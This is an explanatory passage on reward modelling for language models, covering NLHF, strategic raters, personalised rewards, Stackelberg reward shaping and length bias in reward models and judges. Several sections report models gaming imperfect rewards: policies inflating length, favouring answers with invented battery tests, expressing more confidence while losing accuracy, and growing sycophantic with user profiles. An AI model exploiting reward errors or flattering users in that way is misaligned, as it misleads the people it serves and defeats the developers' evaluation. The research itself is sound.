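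Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that, under a KL limit, the distortion of standard reward-model training can grow exponentially in β. The distortion has no upper bound if the developer can choose which pairs of answers to compare, instead of drawing the two answers independently. The exponential result requires the compared answers to differ greatly from those the base model tends to give. It is an open question how bad the distortion can get when the compared answers match the base model's. Developers often sample the compared answers from their own models, so the exponential case may be far from ordinary practice.

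### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) lets a developer avoid reducing win rates to scores. It treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same request and a random user picks the answer she prefers. A policy's payoff is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing, so the game is zero-sum. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, no rival within the KL limit can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play, training a policy against versions of itself.

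The difference from reward-model training is clearest when preferences form a cycle. Suppose users prefer answer X to Y 60% of the time, Y to Z 70% of the time, and Z to X 70% of the time. Y has the highest Borda score, so reward-model training with no KL limit always gives Y, even though users would prefer a policy that always gave X 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives X and Y 40% of the time each and Z 20% of the time, and every other policy ties with it. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes a sequential game instead, notes that the equilibrium has to mix answers whenever no answer is preferred by a majority to each of the others. Two students with identical needs may get different recommendations by chance.

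Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit and however the developer chooses the pairs. The proof is short. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted rival, including the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises average utility. They then bound the curved choice probability by straight lines. Writing $U$ for average utility, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve and $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$, they get

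$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi_{\text{NLHF}}\succ\pi^*)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14\,U(\pi_{\text{NLHF}})-\ell\,U(\pi^*)\Big).$$

So NLHF achieves at least $4\ell$ times the best average utility. At β = 5 that is 39%, which corresponds to the 2.53 in the table.

NLHF can't supply information that the comparisons lack. In the original laptop example, it always gives B, because B wins 51.4% of the time, and students get the same 0.14 as under a reward model. In the example with C, D and E, it would choose D.

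A better worst case also doesn't imply a better result for any particular population. If a user picks the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, as Gölz and colleagues suppose, β is about 4.6 and NLHF's distortion is at most 2.34. Typical losses may be much smaller than this bound. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with each simulated choice following the ratings exactly. This makes β infinite, so the theory guarantees nothing. Yet when they compared NLHF's mix of coffees with the best single mix for each of six overlapping groups, the ratio for the worst-served group averaged only 1.28.

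In their experiment, NLHF raised average welfare compared with serving the four coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. Random serving had a worst-group ratio of just 1.12.

### Why raters might exaggerate

This section has so far assumed that raters report their preferences honestly. But raters who care what the assistant does may gain by overstating their preferences.

Suppose two university departments of equal size share the cost of fine-tuning one assistant. Each department reports how much it values two answers, and the provider maximises the sum of the reported values minus a KL penalty with a weight of 0.25. The base model gives each answer half the time.

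| | Honest reports | Engineering exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering's reported values for A and B | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Arts' reported values for A and B | 0.2 and 1 | 0.2 and 1 |
| How often the assistant gives A | 23% | 69% |
| Engineering's true average value | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Arts' true average value | 0.81 | 0.45 |

When engineering pretends that B is worthless, it gains 0.23 and arts loses 0.37. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* that a group can generally gain this way when the provider maximises total reported value. If the group values some answers more than others and none at zero, it gains by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the others report. They propose charging each group for the loss its report imposes on the others, as some auctions do, which makes honest reporting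 each group's best choice. Their experiments with language models confirmed that misreporting could benefit a group and that the charges removed the incentive.

Charges might suit departments sharing a bill, but not thousands of hired raters. Without charges, ensuring that raters have no reason to lie can greatly reduce welfare. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting, can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. But with one existing method that isn't strategyproof, a single strategic rater can ruin the result almost completely by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

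One compromise is to estimate how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer and take the median for each feature. A rater whose weight is already above the median can't move it by claiming a higher one. This method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. The proof assumes, among other things, that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. That may not be possible in practice, since longer answers, for instance, tend to be more detailed.

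Another way to make exaggeration useless is to ignore the intensity of people's preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that voting separately on each choice the assistant faces is strategyproof, because only the direction of each person's preference counts. Following the preferences of one person picked at random is also strategyproof. But the best choice in the laptop example depends on intensity. A vote there gives B by 70 to 30, for an average utility of 0.14, and following a random student gives 0.19, both well below A's 0.30.

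These results concern incentives and are not evidence that hired raters misreport in practice. A rater who is one of thousands and may never use the assistant has little reason to misreport. The incentive is stronger for organised groups and for customers who supply their own reward models.

### Giving different users different rewards

Much of the conflict disappears if users don't all have to get the same answer. In the laptop example, recommending A to the students who need a graphics card and B to the others yields an average utility of 0.44, nearly 50% more than the best single answer does. Giving separate answers also weakens students' motive to exaggerate, since one student's recommendation no longer affects another's.

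*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model with two parts. The first part, shared by all users, scores an answer on features learned from many raters' comparisons. The second is a set of weights for each user, and the reward that user gives an answer is the weighted sum of its feature scores. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes just a few comparisons.

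In their experiments, the benefit grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. Their theory implies that when users agree, a personalised model needs more data and gains nothing. It also favours collecting a few comparisons from many raters over many from a few, because extra data from the same people doesn't show how others differ. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that raters must vary in the preferences that could change which answer the assistant recommends, and that demographic variety doesn't ensure this.

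Developers can also personalise by group, using information from users' accounts. Brodkey and colleagues' method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and blends the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. When a user compares answers, the method updates the mix for each of their groups. They prove that the method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee for every group at once, and that a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows it.

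On the coffee ratings, their method had a worst-group ratio of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.07. Both tests had only a handful of options and groups, and the researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed. The problem is much harder for an assistant that writes free text for millions of people.

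Broader comparisons have found more mixed results. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight personalisation methods on three datasets. When users disagreed strongly, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods. Personalisation barely helped on human ratings of summaries, where the raters mostly agreed. A separate reward model for each user did well, and adding information shared across users improved on it by up to 6%.

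The separate models also worked for a simulated user whose preferences matched the majority's only 33% of the time, while the ordinary reward model did not. For new users, the best method needed 30 to 300 comparisons to come close to a model trained on a full personal dataset, and many real users will never supply even 30.

Dong and colleagues also found that personalisation can make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning, an effect they call a personalisation tax. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. On the two datasets with strong disagreement, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. Both datasets were synthetic, and the tests measured how well the reward model judged answers, so the effect on a finished assistant could be larger or smaller.

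More recent reward models still often fail to predict individual preferences. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, created pairs of answers in which one met a particular user's stated needs and the other ignored them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, picked the right one at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. None of the five reward models designed for personalisation exceeded 68%. The comparison puts the personalised models at a disadvantage, because the dataset contains only one request per user and some of these models rely on several. The general models did not see the user's profile, but they could still beat chance because the answers that met personal needs were also somewhat better in general, as human ratings confirmed.

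Knowing more about a user can also make an assistant too agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models agreed with users more when they had a memory profile of the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found, using invented personas, that profiles matched to the user increased inappropriate agreement. Both studies supplied the personal information while the assistant was answering. Training on an individual's choices could add to the problem. If the student who wanted a gaming laptop prefers answers that praise it, a reward model fitted to her choices will learn to score that praise highly.

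## If the user's preferences were known exactly, would optimising them be enough?

Suppose a developer knew exactly how much one user values every possible answer and used those values as the reward. This would remove reward-model error and conflict between users, but the policy could still serve her badly. The KL penalty holds the policy close to the base model, so it may keep habits she dislikes.

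*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) illustrates this with a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. The weight on the KL penalty, β, is 1.

If the reward equals the true utilities, the left-leaning answer gets a weight of $0.9\times e^1=2.45$ and the neutral one $0.1\times e^2=0.74$. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 77% and 23%, so the user's average utility is 1.23. If the developer instead sets rewards of 0 and 3, the weights are 0.9 and $0.1\times e^3=2.01$, and the user's average utility rises to 1.69.

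| | Base model | True utilities as reward | Rewards of 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning answer (utility 1) | 90% | 77% | 31% |
| Neutral answer (utility 2) | 10% | 23% | 69% |
| Average utility | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

So the developer serves this user better by exaggerating her preference than by reporting it accurately.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already shown that the base model's bias remains even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing KL with a related measure of divergence doesn't remove it. They also generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, an open model, and found that the base model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that some of this imbalance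 comes from answer length rather than content, since a longer text usually has a much lower probability.

### Choosing the reward first

Wang and colleagues treat reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower then makes its best response. The leader is a reward designer who knows the user's utility $U$ and can choose any reward $r$ between 0 and a ceiling $B$. The follower is the policy, which maximises that reward minus the KL penalty. The user makes no move. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a method called STA-RLHF that reverses the roles, so that the language model leads and the reward model follows.

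Writing $\pi_r$ for the policy's response to $r$, the designer's problem is

$$\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[U(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le r(x,y)\le B.$$

Without the ceiling on rewards, the designer would give the user's favourite answer an unlimited reward and the policy would always produce it. Wang and colleagues impose the ceiling because very strong rewards lead to over-optimisation in practice.

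They prove that the best reward gives $B$ to every answer whose utility is above a cut-off and 0 to every answer below it. The cut-off differs from request to request and equals the average utility that the resulting policy achieves.

The reason lies in what happens when the designer raises one answer's reward slightly:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[U]}{\partial r(x,y)}=\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\beta}\Big(U(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[U]\Big).$$

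Raising an answer's reward makes that answer more probable and all the others less probable. This helps the user if the answer is better than the current average and hurts her if it is worse. The designer should therefore set the reward to $B$ for every answer above the average and to 0 for every answer below it. In the political example with $B=3$, the cut-off is 1.69, and the optimal rewards are the 0 and 3 in the table.

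The best reward doesn't always single out the user's favourite answer. Wang and colleagues give an example with five answers, in which the base model rarely gives the favourite. Rewarding only the favourite yields an average utility of 1.06, compared with 1.39 when the second and third best are rewarded too. A bounded reward can add only a little probability to very rare answers. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if the base model gives rewarded answers with probability $p$, optimisation can shift at most $(e^{B/\beta}-1)p$ of the total probability. With $B/\beta=3$ and $p=0.1\%$, that is less than 2 percentage points. Reshaping the reward can therefore substantially weaken a habit only if the base model already breaks it sometimes.

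### Finding the cut-off

The designer can't list every possible answer, so the algorithm samples $M$ answers from the base model and scores each one. Let $k=e^{B/\beta}$, the most by which the reward can multiply the odds of one answer over another. For a trial cut-off $m$, the algorithm computes

$$\hat F(m)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,(U_i-m),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } U_i<m\\ k & \text{if } U_i\ge m.\end{cases}$$

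$\hat F(m)$ is positive if a policy trained with cut-off $m$ would achieve an average utility above $m$, and negative if the average would be below $m$. The right cut-off is where $\hat F$ equals zero. Because $\hat F$ always falls as $m$ rises, the algorithm can find that point by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

In the political example, the search starts with the interval from 1 to 2. If we use the exact probabilities instead of a sample, $F(1.5)=0.55$, so the cut-off must be higher, and $F(1.75)=-0.17$, so it must be lower. The interval is now 1.5 to 1.75, and further halving leads to 1.69.

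With a hard cut-off, a tiny change in score can move an answer's reward from 0 to $B$. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a soft version,

$$r_{\text{soft}}(x,y)=\frac{B}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha(U(x,y)-m)\big)}.$$

The method is called Stackelberg reward shaping (SRS). At α = 0, every answer gets the same reward and the policy stays at the base model. As α grows, the reward approaches the hard cut-off.

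### Would lowering β do the same?

In the two-answer example, lowering β has the same effect as widening the gap between the rewards. The policy depends only on that gap divided by β, so a gap of 3 at β = 1 gives the same policy as the true gap of 1 at β = 1/3. The developer could instead report the user's utilities accurately and weaken the penalty.

With more than two answers, lowering β is usually better. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that optimising a reward at a suitable β gives the highest average reward of any policy within a given KL limit. So if the reward is the user's true utility, optimising a reshaped version of it cannot do better at the same divergence. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the divergence never shrinks as β falls, so a developer can keep lowering β until the policy reaches the KL limit.

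The student's laptop request shows the difference. As before, the base model names one laptop 60% of the time, compares five 30% of the time and asks a clarifying question 10% of the time. Suppose the student values these responses at 0, 1 and 2 respectively. With $B=2$ and β = 1, the optimal cut-off is 1.08, so only the clarifying question earns a reward.

| | True utility, β = 1 | Cut-off reward, β = 1 | True utility, β = 0.86 |
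|---|---|---|---|
| One laptop (utility 0) | 28% | 37% | 23% |
| Five compared (utility 1) | 38% | 18% | 37% |
| Clarifying question (utility 2) | 34% | 45% | 40% |
| Average utility | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| KL divergence | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The cut-off reward beats the true utility at β = 1, as the theorem implies. But lowering β to 0.86 produces a larger gain with slightly less divergence, because the policy still distinguishes the comparison from the single guess. The theorem identifies the best reward for a fixed β, which suits a designer who supplies a reward to someone else's training process. A developer who controls both the reward and the training process can change β instead.

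The KL penalty may also be a fair estimate of real harm, if answers far from the base model are less fluent or less reliable in ways that $U$ leaves out. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that when the estimate is fair, the true reward is the best one to optimise. In the political example, utility minus the KL penalty is 1.16 with the true utilities and 0.69 with the exaggerated ones. Exaggeration helps the user only if the penalty overstates the harm of moving away from the base model.

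### What a cut-off does to reward errors

The case for a cut-off is stronger when the reward is imperfect. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes $U$ is known, but in practice they replace it with a learned reward model, so the method can amplify or limit that model's errors.

In the earlier laptop example, the base model gives a passable answer 50% of the time, a good answer 49% of the time, and an answer with invented battery tests 1% of the time. These answers have true values of 1, 2 and 0 respectively, but their learned rewards are 1, 2 and 3.

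| | Learned reward, β = 0.5 | Cut-off reward, B/β = 3 | Cut-off reward, B/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | none | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Share of answers with invented tests | 12% | 2% | 36% |
| Average learned reward | 2.01 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Average true value | 1.66 | 1.91 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

At $B/\beta=3$, the cut-off protects the student by giving the good recommendation and the invented tests the same reward, so the overrated answer gains nothing from its extra point. Optimising the learned reward directly, at about the same divergence, makes invented tests six times as common.

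At $B/\beta=4$, the same method fails badly. The policy can now reach an average learned reward above 2, so the cut-off rises past the good recommendation and only the invented tests earn a reward. The switch happens at about $B/\beta=3.9$, where the average true value drops from 1.94 to 0.99 but the learned reward hardly changes, so a developer who watched only the learned reward would not notice.

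The ceiling gives some protection, since the policy can't make any answer more than $k$ times as likely as it was under the base model. If 1% of the base model's answers have a particular flaw, at most $k$% of the new policy's answers can have it. That limit is 2.7% at $B/\beta=1$ and 20% at $B/\beta=3$, but when $B/\beta$ is above about 4.6 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, rely on a similar limit. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015).

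Inference-time pessimism, Huang and colleagues' method, also samples answers to find a cut-off for each request, but they derived it assuming that the reward model makes errors. Because its weights rise gradually from the cut-off, a small error there makes only a small difference. They also prove that every such method, however it reshapes the scores, loses at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ of true reward in the worst case. Here ε is again the reward model's error, and $C$, which must be at least 16, measures how rare the desired answers are.

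### Experiments with shaped rewards

Wang and colleagues tested SRS while the assistant was answering, without retraining the assistant. They used SRS to reshape the rewards in two existing methods that steer the choice of each token (a word or part of one). ARGS uses the reward model to score the ten most likely next tokens. Controlled decoding trains a separate network to predict the finished answer's reward from a partial answer.

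The assistants were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The requests came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, which records Reddit users' preferences. The baselines included the unshaped reward and two simple ways of rescaling scores, one using the lowest and highest sampled scores and the other using the mean and standard deviation. The table gives average rewards on 1,000 test requests. The last column reports GPT-4's comparison of SRS with the unshaped reward on 300 requests.

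| Model, data and method | Base model | Unshaped | Better rescaling | SRS | SRS wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
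| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

SRS had the highest reward in all six settings, beating the unshaped reward by 0.10 to 0.32. Controlled decoding with Llama is missing because it didn't improve on the base model even before shaping.

Averaged over the settings, SRS won or tied 67% of comparisons against the unshaped reward, and 70% and 67% against the two rescalings. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the published rates count ties in favour of SRS and don't separate them from wins. If a third of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 67%.

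The experiments partly address whether lowering β would have been enough. Wang and colleagues chose the β at which the unshaped reward performed best before over-optimisation set in, then used the same β for SRS. In a separate test with ARGS and no ceiling, lowering β raised the reward, but the steered answers eventually won or tied against the base model's less than 40% of the time when GPT-4 compared them. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this. The main comparison still favours SRS somewhat, because Wang and colleagues also tuned $B$ and α for it, trying five values of one and three of the other.

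The version they tested differs from the theorem's optimum because they limited $k$ to 2 when estimating the cut-off. They did this for numerical stability, although their settings often imply a far larger value. Suppose ten sampled answers score 1 to 10. With their settings for controlled decoding on HH-RLHF, the theorem's cut-off is just below 10, so only the top answer is above it. With $k$ limited to 2, the cut-off is about 6.4 and four answers are above it. The lower cut-off may be safer, since in the battery example it would be 1.68 and the good recommendation would stay above it however high the ceiling was. The estimated cut-off also outperformed a plain average of the sampled scores, with a reward of 3.40 against 3.30 for ARGS on SHP and 3.37 against 3.18 for controlled decoding.

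Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee against over-optimisation is weak for whole answers. They prove that the KL divergence is at most $TB/\beta$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. With the ARGS settings they used for Qwen on HH-RLHF ($B=15$, $\beta=2$), the bound for a 128-token answer is 960, compared with about 4.5 for best-of-256. The actual divergence may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

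Wang and colleagues tested whether SRS merely exploited one reward model by steering with one and scoring the answers with another. SRS beat the unshaped reward in all three pairings, with scores of 3.40 against 3.20, −0.66 against −0.97, and −4.52 against −4.58. The gain was smallest in the last pairing, where the two reward models disagreed on 40% of comparisons. SRS also held up when they added random noise to the reward, but so did the unshaped reward, and independent noise is not the main cause of over-optimisation.

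None of these tests measures the utility of the person making the request. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to dispose of electronic waste improperly. The unshaped policy lists practices to avoid, while SRS refuses and recommends recycling. Refusing may be right for the provider or society, but the refusal's higher reward doesn't show that this user valued it more.

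## Do reward models make answers too long?

Suppose an answer of $L$ words is worth $\ln L - L/200$ to its reader. The logarithm means that each doubling of length adds the same amount of useful information, and the second term accounts for the effort of reading. The value peaks at 200 words. A reward model that scores only the information gives $\ln L$, which keeps rising as the answer gets longer.

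A KL penalty slows the growth in length. Suppose the lengths of the base model's answers follow a gamma distribution (a hump with a long right tail) with a mean of 150 words and shape parameter 3. Optimisation multiplies the probability of each length $L$ by $L^{1/\beta}$, which raises the average to $150+50/\beta$ words.

| | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 150 | 200 | 350 | 650 |
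| Average reward | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.78 | 6.44 |
| Average value to the reader | 4.08 | 4.17 | 4.03 | 3.19 |

Mild optimisation helps here, because the base model's answers were slightly too short. Stronger optimisation keeps raising the reward while the reader loses out.

Early reward models behaved much like this one. Some current ones still favour long answers, while others penalise length so much that they score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

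### How much of the early gains came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT has human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

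To separate the effect of length from other improvements, *A Long Way to Go* sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. If training had improved the content, answers of the same length should have scored higher than before. The gain within buckets was only 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from answers getting longer. The WebGPT figure is less reliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

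Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. An answer got the highest score if it hit a target length, and a lower score the further it was from the target. They also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, according to language models simulating human raters.

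| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The simulated raters' preference for length may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and did no better than the starting model, while the length-only policy won more often with an average of 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

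When the WebGPT comparisons were balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length went from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Much of what it had learned about quality apparently depended on length.

### Length-controlled leaderboards

A biased judge can also reward developers for making their assistants wordier. AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, has an LLM judge compare each assistant's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that a developer could easily game the leaderboard. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when they told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

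Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta L/s\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{request}}\Big).$$

σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so once the difference is very large, increasing it further has little effect. The last term allows for some requests being harder than others. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate.

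Suppose an assistant's model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the request term, the judge prefers its answers 55% of the time, or 40% without the length term.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were verbose. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous assistants, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Developers can still game the corrected win rate somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length its developers told it to aim for.

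The correction compares answers as if they were the same length as the baseline's, which may not be the length a reader wants. It also removes credit for useful extra length. An assistant could therefore rank highly on the corrected leaderboard and still write answers that are too long.

### What current reward models favour

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be made longer without becoming wrong. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180, and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 480. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the short version or the wordy one.

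All five models failed this test, but in different ways. The oldest, built on a model called DeBERTa, scored correct answers hardly any better than wrong ones of similar length, but often scored the correct answer higher when it was wordier. Several of the newer models scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

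The mathematics test may exaggerate how much these models penalise length in general. On RewardBench 2, a broader set of requests, Fein and colleagues found that the rewards of one leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still correlated with length at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better. When they generated 64 answers to each open-ended request, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same request averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

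Curating the data doesn't always work either. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained an ordinary reward model on comparisons in which the preferred answers were shorter on average. Its scores still correlated with answer length (0.53) on a separate benchmark.

LLM judges also favour longer answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every AI judge tested significantly favoured the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equally good. The bias hardly affected the ranking of assistants, because it mattered mainly in close comparisons and didn't favour particular assistants.

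### Penalties and corrections

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount per word or token from the reward. In the opening example, a penalty of $L/200$ gives exactly the right reward, while a penalty of $L/100$ would make the reward highest at 100 words. Neither penalty would suit a second reader whose reading burden is $L/800$ and for whom 800 words is the best length. The developer has to choose a single rate for all requests and readers.

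A second method, locally weighted regression, estimates the bias from the scores themselves. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length, then subtracts the curve's value from each answer's reward. This can overcorrect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied it to FsfairX, a 2024 reward model. Before the correction, FsfairX picked the better answer 88% of the time when it was the more elaborately styled one and 50% when it was the plainer one. Afterwards, the figures were 60% and 80%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the correction had mostly replaced one bias with its opposite.

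Other methods change what happens inside the reward model. Li and colleagues' method, DIR, trains it to predict preferences while hiding which answer is longer:

$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\,\text{request and answers})\;-\;\lambda\, I(\text{preference};\,\text{which answer is longer}).$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Neither term is practical to compute directly, so DIR approximates them in a repeated cycle:

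1. The reward model converts both answers into internal representations, which are lists of numbers.
2. A small second network learns to guess from the difference between them whether the preferred answer is the longer one.
3. The reward model updates its parameters to predict the raters' choices while making the second network's guesses less informative.

Unlike a correlation-based correction, this method can also remove non-linear links between reward and length. But the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, and a policy trained on the new reward gave answers averaging 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

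Li and colleagues also report that the policy's average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three quarters of that gain came from one trivia benchmark. Training with an existing reward model had already produced most of the improvement on that benchmark, and gave an average of 63.3% across all nine. A plain length penalty lowered the average to 61.4%, although it slightly helped a second, less thoroughly trained assistant.

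Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model without retraining it. They average its internal activations over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct ones, and scale the result to get a direction $p$ of length one. When the model scores a new answer with activations $h$, they remove the part that lies along that direction:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

The rest of the model then computes the reward as usual. Because the method removes the direction whether the model favours long or short answers, it can correct both biases. On mathematics problems with 64 sampled answers each, the average within-problem correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute size, and best-of-n accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The edit thus removes most of the measured bias with little loss on RewardBench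 2, but users would notice almost no improvement in accuracy.

Shinoda and colleagues instead looked for neurons whose activity tracks length or one of four other surface features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. They set those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values. To compare methods, they used each version of GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, to pick the best and worst of five answers to each request, then trained a Llama assistant on those pairs. The win rates come from AlpacaEval.

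| Reward used to pick the answers | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| Length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| Locally weighted regression | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| Fixed neurons | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |

Only the penalty made answers much shorter. It had the best length-controlled win rate but the worst ordinary win rate, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on the measure. Fixing neurons improved both win rates but left answers as long as before, so it would not save users any reading time.

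### When suppressing length shifts the pressure elsewhere

A policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may exploit another error in the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the leading Skywork reward model, with length penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The table compares the results for penalties of 0 and 8.

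| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

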